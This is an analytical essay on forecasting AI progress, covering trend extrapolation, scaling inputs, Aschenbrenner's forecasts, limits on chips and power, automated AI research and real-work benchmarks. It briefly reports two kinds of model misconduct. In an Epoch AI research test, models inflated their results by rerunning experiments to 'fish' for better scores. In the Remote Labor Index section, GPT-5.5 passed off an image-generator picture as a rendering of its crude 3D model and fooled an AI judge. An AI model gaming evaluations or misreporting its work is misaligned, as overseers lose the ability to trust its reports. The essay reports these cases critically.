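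Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't trust anyone's understanding of AI, he recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend will last D years in total and has lasted T years so far. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction that has passed, T/D, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if D is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/D is at most T/(T + t). Since all fractions are equally likely, the probability of this is

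P = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is therefore 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, the figure he gives.

| Trend began in | Age in 2026 | Chance of two more years | Chance of ten more years |
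|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 88% | 58% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 41% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

All three starting dates are defensible. In 2012 a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and investment in the method then grew rapidly. METR's data begin in 2019. The faster growth that METR and Epoch AI found began in 2024. Alexander defines T as the time since the trend last changed shape, which favours 2024. With that date, the rule gives an even chance that the current pace ends within two years and a one-in-six chance that it lasts another ten. The 58% applies to a much looser trend of fast progress in general, so it doesn't support projecting a 3.5-month doubling time for a decade.

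A trend can also end because progress speeds up. This happened in 2024, when the seven-month trend ended and people who had expected it to continue underestimated AI. The rule gives the chance of a change but not its direction.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask how long a boom will last when it has become impossible to ignore, and that may typically happen late in the boom. Anyone who knows something about the case can also easily make a better prediction than the rule does. By the rule, a four-month-old baby that has just doubled its birth weight has an even chance of keeping up that growth for another four months, but growth charts show that it won't. Forecasters also know something about AI's inputs. According to *METR Time Horizons*, for example, continuing to add computing power at the recent rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Alexander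 would accept this objection, since he offers the rule only to people who refuse to use such knowledge.

His challenge to them is fair. Someone who says that nobody understands AI progress, but predicts that it will stop within a year or two, is claiming knowledge that they say nobody has. But the same ignorance doesn't justify confidence that the trend will last. For a trend that started in 2019, the rule makes a change within ten years slightly more likely than not.

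### How forecast error grows with distance

Even a trend that continues may not follow its line exactly. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how far technologies stray from their trends. Using historical costs for 53 technologies, most of which had fallen roughly exponentially, they repeatedly forecast later costs from earlier ones and compared the errors with those a simple model predicted.

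In that model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from n years of data and projects it τ years ahead. There are two sources of error. The shocks of the coming years add up, which contributes a variance of K²τ, where K is the typical size of one year's shock. The estimated rate is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it, and this error repeats every year, contributing K²τ²/n. In the simplest version of the model, where each shock is independent of the last, the total is

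variance of error = K² × (τ + τ²/n)

The first part dominates at short distances, but once τ is larger than n, the error in the rate does, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to distance. Because this error is in a logarithm, it multiplies or divides the forecast.

To apply this to time horizons, suppose that a one-year forecast based on seven years of data is typically wrong by a factor of two. The next table gives the typical error for forecasts further ahead and for forecasts based on only the last two years of data.

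| Years ahead | Typical error, seven years of data | Typical error, two years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 2 | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 3.7 |
| 5 | Factor of 6.7 | Factor of 15 |
| 10 | Factor of 24 | Factor of 150 |

Using the shorter record loses very little accuracy in a one-year forecast and picks up a recent change of pace, but it is much worse for a ten-year forecast.

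The past year gives a rough test of short-range projections. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 16 hours a year later, and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 52. METR's new tasks put the leading models at about a working week, or 40 hours, though the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for some speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. All of these forecasts were within a factor of three of METR's figure.

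After ten years, the two doubling times give horizons that differ by a factor of about 145,000, a thousand times the largest error in the table. Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for bad luck and for a badly estimated rate, but it assumes a single underlying rate throughout, and AI's rate appears to have changed at least once in seven years.

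## What has driven progress and whether it can last

Knowing what caused a trend can help predict when its pace will change, which is often impossible from its past values alone. The airspeed record is a good example. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official record in 1906, at 41 kilometres an hour, and by 1939 a German propeller plane had reached 755. Propellers lose efficiency when their blade tips approach the speed of sound, so engineers had good reason to think propeller planes were near their limit. Jet engines avoid that problem, and in 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 3,530 kilometres an hour.

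No jet has officially beaten that speed since. The record doubled about every 17 years between 1939 and 1976, and at that rate it would have reached about 28,000 kilometres an hour in 2026, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane, had flown at twice the SR-71's speed in 1967. But faster planes were very expensive, satellites could photograph the same targets, and, as Alexander says, nobody wanted to pay for the next step. To have a chance of foreseeing this, a forecaster had to look beyond the speeds and ask what had pushed the record up and who would keep paying for it.

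### Computation, algorithms, data and training methods

Developers have improved AI over the past decade in four main ways. They have used more computation to train models, found algorithms that need less computation for the same result, collected better training data, and added new kinds of training for models that have already learned to predict text.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gathered estimates of progress in computation and algorithms in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The computation used to train the leading systems had grown by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year for a decade and a half, several times faster than chips ordinarily improve, mainly because companies spent far more. Algorithms had improved at a similar rate. In image recognition, where researchers published most of their methods,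 the computation needed for a given result fell by half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain, because the leading companies have stopped publishing such details.

Effective compute combines the two. It is the computation used in training, adjusted for algorithms that get more from each operation. If computation and efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, then after t years

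effective compute = 10^(0.5t) × 10^(0.5t) = 10^t

times its starting value. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 4.75 years before the end of 2027, so by then effective compute would have grown by a factor of 10^4.75, or about 56,000.

The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, which is hard to measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 4,800 between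 GPT-4 and the end of 2027, less than a tenth of the first figure.

| Cause | Growth a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.2-fold | Leading systems, about 15 years to 2024 |
| Efficiency, data and algorithms together | 3.2-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2021; less certain for language |
| Efficiency from better data | 1.5-fold | Patel and Han's small models, 2019–2025 |
| Efficiency from better recipes | 1.2-fold | The same |
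| New training methods | No agreed rate | Large gains on particular tests |

Small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Patel and Han's biggest training runs used about a millionth of the computation that went into GPT-4. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for a large model, which has room to absorb poor text along with good. Better recipes may matter more, because they mainly made it possible to do very large training runs without breakdowns. Some algorithms also help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger.

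New training methods are the hardest cause of progress to quantify. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers have also taught models to reason in steps and given them tools such as web browsers. Aschenbrenner calls such gains "unhobbling" because he thinks models often have abilities they cannot yet use. On one set of METR's tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% with only its basic training to 20% in the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with further training and better tools, all with the same underlying model.

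### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner used these causes to extend the trend to 2027. He first compares AI in 2024 with AI a decade earlier, when identifying simple images of cats and dogs was an achievement. One of his examples is MATH, a benchmark of problems from school competitions. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and its creators doubted that larger models alone would do much better. About a year later the best models solved half, and by 2024 they solved more than 90%.

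He compares GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and could write a few plausible sentences, to a preschooler, and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school pupil. By his count, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between the two, while unhobbling turned a text predictor into a chatbot. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and more unhobbling that would turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague. A second jump as large as the first would take AI from the level of a good pupil to that of an expert.

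The input counts can be checked, and some are less favourable than the headline claim. Computation alone grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about twice as fast as its long-run trend, because GPT-2 was small enough to scale up quickly. Repeating that jump would therefore require either unusually fast growth in spending or faster progress in algorithms. At the low end of Aschenbrenner's range, the second jump would fall well short of the first.

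The school-age scale has drawn the sharpest criticism. Critics object that Aschenbrenner made it up, since nobody measured GPT-2 as a preschooler or GPT-4 as a pupil. He admits that the comparison is "difficult and flawed", and notes that GPT-4 was better than clever pupils at some tasks and unable to do others. Labelling models by their weakest skills would have produced a much lower line. The analogy also gives little support to a second jump of equal size, because most people's general reasoning changes far less between ages 17 and 30 than between ages 4 and 17. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the essay's claims rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny, and the school-age analogy is one of them.

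Without the scale, the argument is weaker but still has force. Earlier growth in effective compute had brought large gains in ability, and similar growth was likely over the next few years, so it was reasonable to expect further large gains. This does not show that the gains would amount to advanced AI. Aschenbrenner is inconsistent about how much he claims. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and later writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." He also says that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if developers run out of data.

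Most of his technical forecasts have held up well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the evidence up to May 2026, credits him with predicting reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced three months after his essay. He also expected models to master GPQA, a test of doctorate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score rose from about 60% when he wrote to 94% by May 2026. His claim that electricity rather than chips would limit American data centres became the common view in the industry. His political forecasts were much less accurate. The United States did not merge its AI companies into a national project, and it loosened export controls on chips, which he had expected it to tighten.

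The inputs were close to his forecasts but uneven. Public estimates in mid-2025 put several OpenAI and Anthropic models a third to a half of an order of magnitude below his trend for computation, while a model from Elon Musk's xAI was above it. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with the 300,000 his trend implied. His central claim about 2027 has not been settled.

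### Reinforcement learning and pretraining loss

Aschenbrenner expected larger and more efficient base models to provide most of the measurable growth, but OpenAI's base models improved little for almost three years. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning models. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

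This makes the forecast's success less reassuring. Progress continued, but much of it came from a cause whose growth rate is unknown. Epoch AI also cannot separate that cause's effect from those of two others, because within the same few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computation when answering, and taught them to write out their reasoning.

There is reason to expect the boost from reinforcement learning to fade. A developer that spends 1% of its training computation on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, by raising the share to 50%. After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as the total budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this shift caused the recent acceleration in METR's data and was already almost complete for some models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If so, the lasting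 effect is to bring the older trend forward by less than a year.

In 2026, however, pretraining started to improve again. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The measure, called log-perplexity, is the average of

−log(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a reduction that used to take four years takes about seven months.

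Scaling laws would normally lead us to expect the loss to fall more and more slowly when effective compute grows steadily. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute removes a tenth of the loss that a better model could avoid. Starting from 1, that part of the loss falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then about 0.73. A sevenfold acceleration would have to come from a burst of extra computation or better methods, or from a fault in the measurement.

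Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real, though the graph showing it may be flawed. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces during the period, and may not have corrected for this.

Even a real acceleration may be temporary. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation fits the timing and doesn't require a new source of progress. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either of METR's two lines. That average is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one. If research itself has become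 faster instead, loss should keep falling quickly after OpenAI has caught up, so another year of data should help decide between the two explanations.

### Chips, power, money, data and running costs

Each of the main inputs to AI progress has a limit, and simple calculations give a rough date for reaching most of these limits. Reaching one would slow that input but would not stop all progress, because the others could keep growing.

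**Chips.** In 2025, AI processors took an estimated 6–7% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. The number of wafers used for them had roughly doubled in a year. If that share kept doubling every year, it would pass 50% in 2028 and reach 100% in 2029. Growth would then depend on how fast TSMC and its rivals could build factories, which takes years. Shortages of particular parts can come sooner, and makers of the fast memory that AI chips need had already sold almost all their 2025 output.

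**Power.** The largest training sites drew roughly 0.1 gigawatts in 2024, and the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company were due in 2026, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. If power use kept growing tenfold every two years, the largest sites would draw 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 in 2030, about a fifth of average US electricity use. Companies have begun planning for the step to 10 gigawatts, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt site. But it also reports that waiting times for large gas turbines had reached six years and that manufacturers had sold out through 2027. A company that joined the queue in late 2026 would get its turbine in 2032. Electricity is therefore likely to slow the growth of single sites between 2028 and 2030, although developers can spread training across several sites or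 use smaller turbines.

Aschenbrenner thought a training cluster costing more than $100 billion was plausible by the end of 2027. By his figures, chips improve by only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, so for computation to grow by 5 orders of magnitude in that time, spending has to grow by 3.5 to 4. The cost of the largest cluster would then rise tenfold every two and a half to three years, reaching $1 trillion around 2030 and, around 2033, $10 trillion, or roughly a twelfth of the world's annual output. Companies could pay such sums only if AI was already earning trillions, which would require AI to do a large share of the world's work.

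If spending stopped growing, computation would grow only as fast as chips improved, by 0.1 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, effective compute would still grow by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or fourfold, compared with tenfold before. The actual slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers also need computation to test new algorithms.

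**Data.** In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. Under the usual rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text, the text needed grows with the square root of computation, or 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have used all 30 trillion by mid-2025. They can repeat text, but this stops helping after about 16 passes, which would last them until about 2030. Developers who train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run would reach the limit earlier.

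AI developers are therefore turning to synthetic data, which AI models write. Patel and Han warn that the main source of the gains they measured would stall if synthetic data works badly, though they have no particular reason to expect this. The falling loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 is some evidence that a lack of data is not yet limiting the company's progress, at least for code.

**Running costs.** A developer can also improve results by letting a model run for longer on each question, but then every answer costs more. Suppose a person charges $100 for an hour of work that a model can do for $1, and each year's improvement requires ten times as much computation per hour of work. After two years the model will cost as much as the person, unless computation gets cheaper. Some critics think the most expensive models are already close to this point.

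A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of completing the longest tasks doubles faster than the length of those tasks. If it doesn't, the cost per hour of human work stays the same or falls. Redwood Research argues that most recent progress passes such a test. Past price cuts support this, since Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of solving half of the MATH problems fell almost 1,000-fold in less than two years. Running costs may therefore only briefly delay the use of a new ability.

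| Limit | When it would slow growth, at recent rates |
|---|---|
| Chips | Around 2029, sooner for memory |
| Power | 2028–2030 |
| Money | Early 2030s, unless AI earns trillions of dollars a year |
| Data | 2025 for new text, about 2030 with repetition, later if synthetic data works |
| Running costs | No fixed date |

Several of these dates fall close together, so a forecaster can have some confidence that computation will keep growing for the next two or three years, but much less reason to expect the same growth through 2036. This uncertainty matters more to someone who expects advanced AI to take another decade of steady scaling than to someone who expects it by 2029.

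### AI's contribution to AI research

AI could make up for slower growth in computation by doing AI research. Finding better algorithms faster would raise effective compute even if the number of chips stayed the same, and the improved models might then do research faster still.

How much this helps depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

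1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast as people, the whole job is done 1.8 times as fast. If AI does that half instantly, the job is still done only twice as fast, because people take as long as before over the other half. If AI does 90% of the work at ten times the speed, the job is done 5.3 times as fast. Eventually, therefore, taking over the remaining human tasks matters more than getting faster at the ones AI already does.

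The roughly doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic may be an example. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

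The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic's progress showed no such change in 2024, then sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. In that case, each company has had one boost of the same kind, and Anthropic's speedup is not evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

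A more direct way to judge AI as a researcher is to give it a research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this. Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

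Both models also reported inflated results. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone using these models for research would have to check everything they produced, and slow human work like this limits the overall speed-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match it, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

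The test sets a high standard, because Epoch AI compared the models with one successful paper. Most human researchers given the same processor time would probably not have matched that paper either. But new methods of this quality drive progress in algorithms, and the leading companies employ people who sometimes find them. Owen and Bye note that AI could already write research software and improve a score that people had defined. Their test suggests that in the autumn of 2026 AI was much less dependable at finding a new method and reporting honestly whether it worked.

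Computation may also limit research that AI does on its own. Automated researchers can run many small experiments, but some algorithms show their benefit only in large training runs. Past measurements of algorithmic progress may therefore include gains that depended on growing computation and would not continue without it. Davidson accepts this point but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and computation grows too little in that time to distort the result much.

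### A deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments could also end the trend on purpose. Advanced AI might then be many decades away even if it were technically easy to build.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. The limits were still only a proposal in early December.

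A limit on one cause of progress may shift effort to another. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, or use the waiting time to find better ways of training. For example, a limit set at GPT-4o's pretraining loss would still have allowed OpenAI to build o3, which was far more capable than GPT-4o.

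## Whether the trend leads to advanced AI

Even if the causes of progress last and nobody imposes a slowdown, the argument still depends on its fourth premise, that more progress of this kind leads to advanced AI. AI can improve for years on the measures being charted without getting closer to that result. Critics have doubted the premise since the 1960s, when charts of AI progress were much less impressive.

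### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known AI critic, adopted the term. Dreyfus defined it as the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum with AI at the end of it, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress" (quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, 2021). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

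A monkey that climbs a 30-metre tree does get closer to the moon, by a little less than a ten-millionth of the distance. A chart of record climbs, from shrubs to redwoods, would show a clear upward trend. But the trend would stop at the top of the tallest tree, and the monkey would learn nothing from it about rockets.

*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point using the example of climbing Everest, but warns against overusing it. Sometimes nobody can yet make progress on the real problem, and the best course is to work on related problems until its main parts become clear. The people who developed fireworks were not trying to reach the moon, but their work led to rockets. The comparison therefore shows that progress on a measure isn't enough to establish progress toward the goal. It doesn't show whether AI research is more like climbing a tree or building early rockets,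 and Dreyfus's own answer to that question depended on his view of what computers cannot do.

Mitchell's version is the first of four fallacies that she says lead to overconfident forecasts: the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the text generator GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell thinks the obstacle on this supposed continuum has always been common sense, which includes what infants know about objects, causes and other people, and the ability to use that knowledge in new situations.

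Nine years earlier, Mitchell had told Hanson that research on analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human level in twenty years. If the 2021 paper is right, there may be no good way to estimate that percentage, because nobody knows whether the field's current approach can lead to human-level ability.

### Are today's systems different?

Deep Blue could only play chess. A single model in 2026 can write an essay, repair a program and help prove a theorem, which makes it a much better candidate for a first step toward advanced AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference in terms of jobs. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they retrained for, whereas AI with general cognitive skills could do those jobs too.

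Mitchell's own examples give this reply some support. The 2021 paper names self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. Chatbots that could talk about almost anything appeared the following year, and driverless taxis now work in several cities, though household robots are still poor. The paper also lists the transformer among the methods then causing optimism, and predicts that the cycle of hope and disappointment will probably continue. Transformers became the basis of the chatbots, so in conversation, at least, a method that could have been another dead end led towards the goal.

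Recent models have also improved across very different tasks at once. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares its newest models with their predecessors on fourteen tests, including coding, protein design, chart reading and robotics. The newer models did better on all fourteen. The score for controlling simulated robots rose from 27.6% to 64.9%.

This is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. Anthropic chose the tests, and a model can become good at fourteen kinds of task because its developers trained it on each of them. It would then have fourteen separate skills rather than a general ability. A better check is to give models work that nobody designed as a test for AI and have the people who would normally accept or reject such work judge the results.

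### Code changes that pass tests but fail review

METR did this for software in a study published in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model changes the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the change works. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes by five models as they would in real life. The maintainers reviewed changes to three projects they worked on, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

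Maintainers also disagree about what counts as good work. METR therefore included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% approval got a score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests.

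Some of the rejected changes were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem. This illustrates another of Mitchell's fallacies, naming a test after the skill one hopes it measures. A high score for "resolving issues" meant that the model's code passed a set of tests.

The study is weaker evidence about the direction of progress. If maintainers always approve half of the code that passes the tests, the trend in useful work has the same shape as the trend in scores, only lower. METR did find that approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. The models also had one attempt each, while a human developer would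 read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR did not conclude that models were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 of them, including animations, building plans, product designs and data analyses. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

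An AI system gets the brief and files the freelancer worked from. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best of six systems, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six projects and about $144,000 for the whole set. More than a third of the submissions were incomplete, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

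Part of the problem was how the systems were run. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first systems had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the benchmark's developers now give models up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer approves it or the budget runs out. The limit was $50 a project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run.

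| Date | Best system | Automation rate | How it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | First set-up, with a one-hour limit |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | More software and more time |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to 24 hours and $150, with an AI critic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High-effort setting; score reported by Anthropic |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave the July figure as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. The change in set-up matters more, because the rise from 2.5% reflects it as well as better models. But better models probably explain most of the last jump. Anthropic gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

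The odds of success rose 27-fold, from about 1:39 in October 2025 to 0.7:1 in November 2026, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. If that pace continued for another year, the automation rate would be about 94%.

Even that would not be advanced AI. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues say that a system scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the work it excludes. The index also favours work that a judge can look at or listen to in a web browser. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. They compare this to how coding agents have changed programming.

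The index also raises a problem for forecasts based on METR's time horizons, which depend on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at things a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down a piece of music by ear. A forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks by 2028 may be right about software, but it is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do other work, such as arranging a song.

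Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge. It had tuned the judge to agree with people about earlier models, but the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. A client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model, then produced an attractive picture with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which AI systems still do badly. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could show that they were improving, but not how close they were to professional standards.

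Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The two results are compatible because a report with sound data and a wrong conclusion might earn most of the marks and still need rewriting.

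Together, these tests suggest that benchmark scores exaggerate how much useful work AI can do at a given time. They are weaker evidence that the trend is heading in the wrong direction, because performance on real projects has also risen, and very fast on the Remote Labor Index.

### Learning on the job

Many sceptics now accept that AI will keep improving at self-contained tasks, but think it lacks an ability that more training of the same kind won't provide. The usual example is continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it.

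What a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. It can use new information in the text it is given, and developers can let it keep notes, but it does not learn from working on a project the way a person does. After six months at a company, an employee knows which figures the boss distrusts and which shortcuts have caused trouble, but a model can use that information only if its notes include it.

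Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in a June 2025 essay. On his podcast later that year, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding researchers, told Patel that year that he thought AGI was still ten years away but that the remaining problems were tractable.

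The tests discussed so far don't measure whether models can improve with experience on the job. The Remote Labor Index gives a model everything it needs in the brief, and METR times people who are new to each task, so neither shows how much better a worker would be after six months. Models could excel on both tests and still lack this ability.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes a broader case for a new paradigm. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models will stall short of advanced AI because so much of their ability comes from imitating what people have written. Over thousands of years, humans invented language, farming, science and industry without outside examples to imitate, using brains that hardly changed. Byrnes thinks a learning method closer to the brain's could let a machine do the same.

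AI's recent mathematical results count somewhat against the claim about imitation. Williams reported that Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when there was no written proof to copy. But a person helped steer that work, and a proof-checker can immediately show whether a step is valid. Byrnes's point is about domains where people had to work out for themselves what counted as success.

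Byrnes's conclusion also gives little support to the claim that advanced AI is distant. He expects the missing method to be fairly simple, and thinks that once someone finds it, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. If he is right, people couldn't predict that jump from the current trend.

### "New Paradigms Won't Save You"

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to the argument that advanced AI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that it needs one, but denies that it must therefore be far off.

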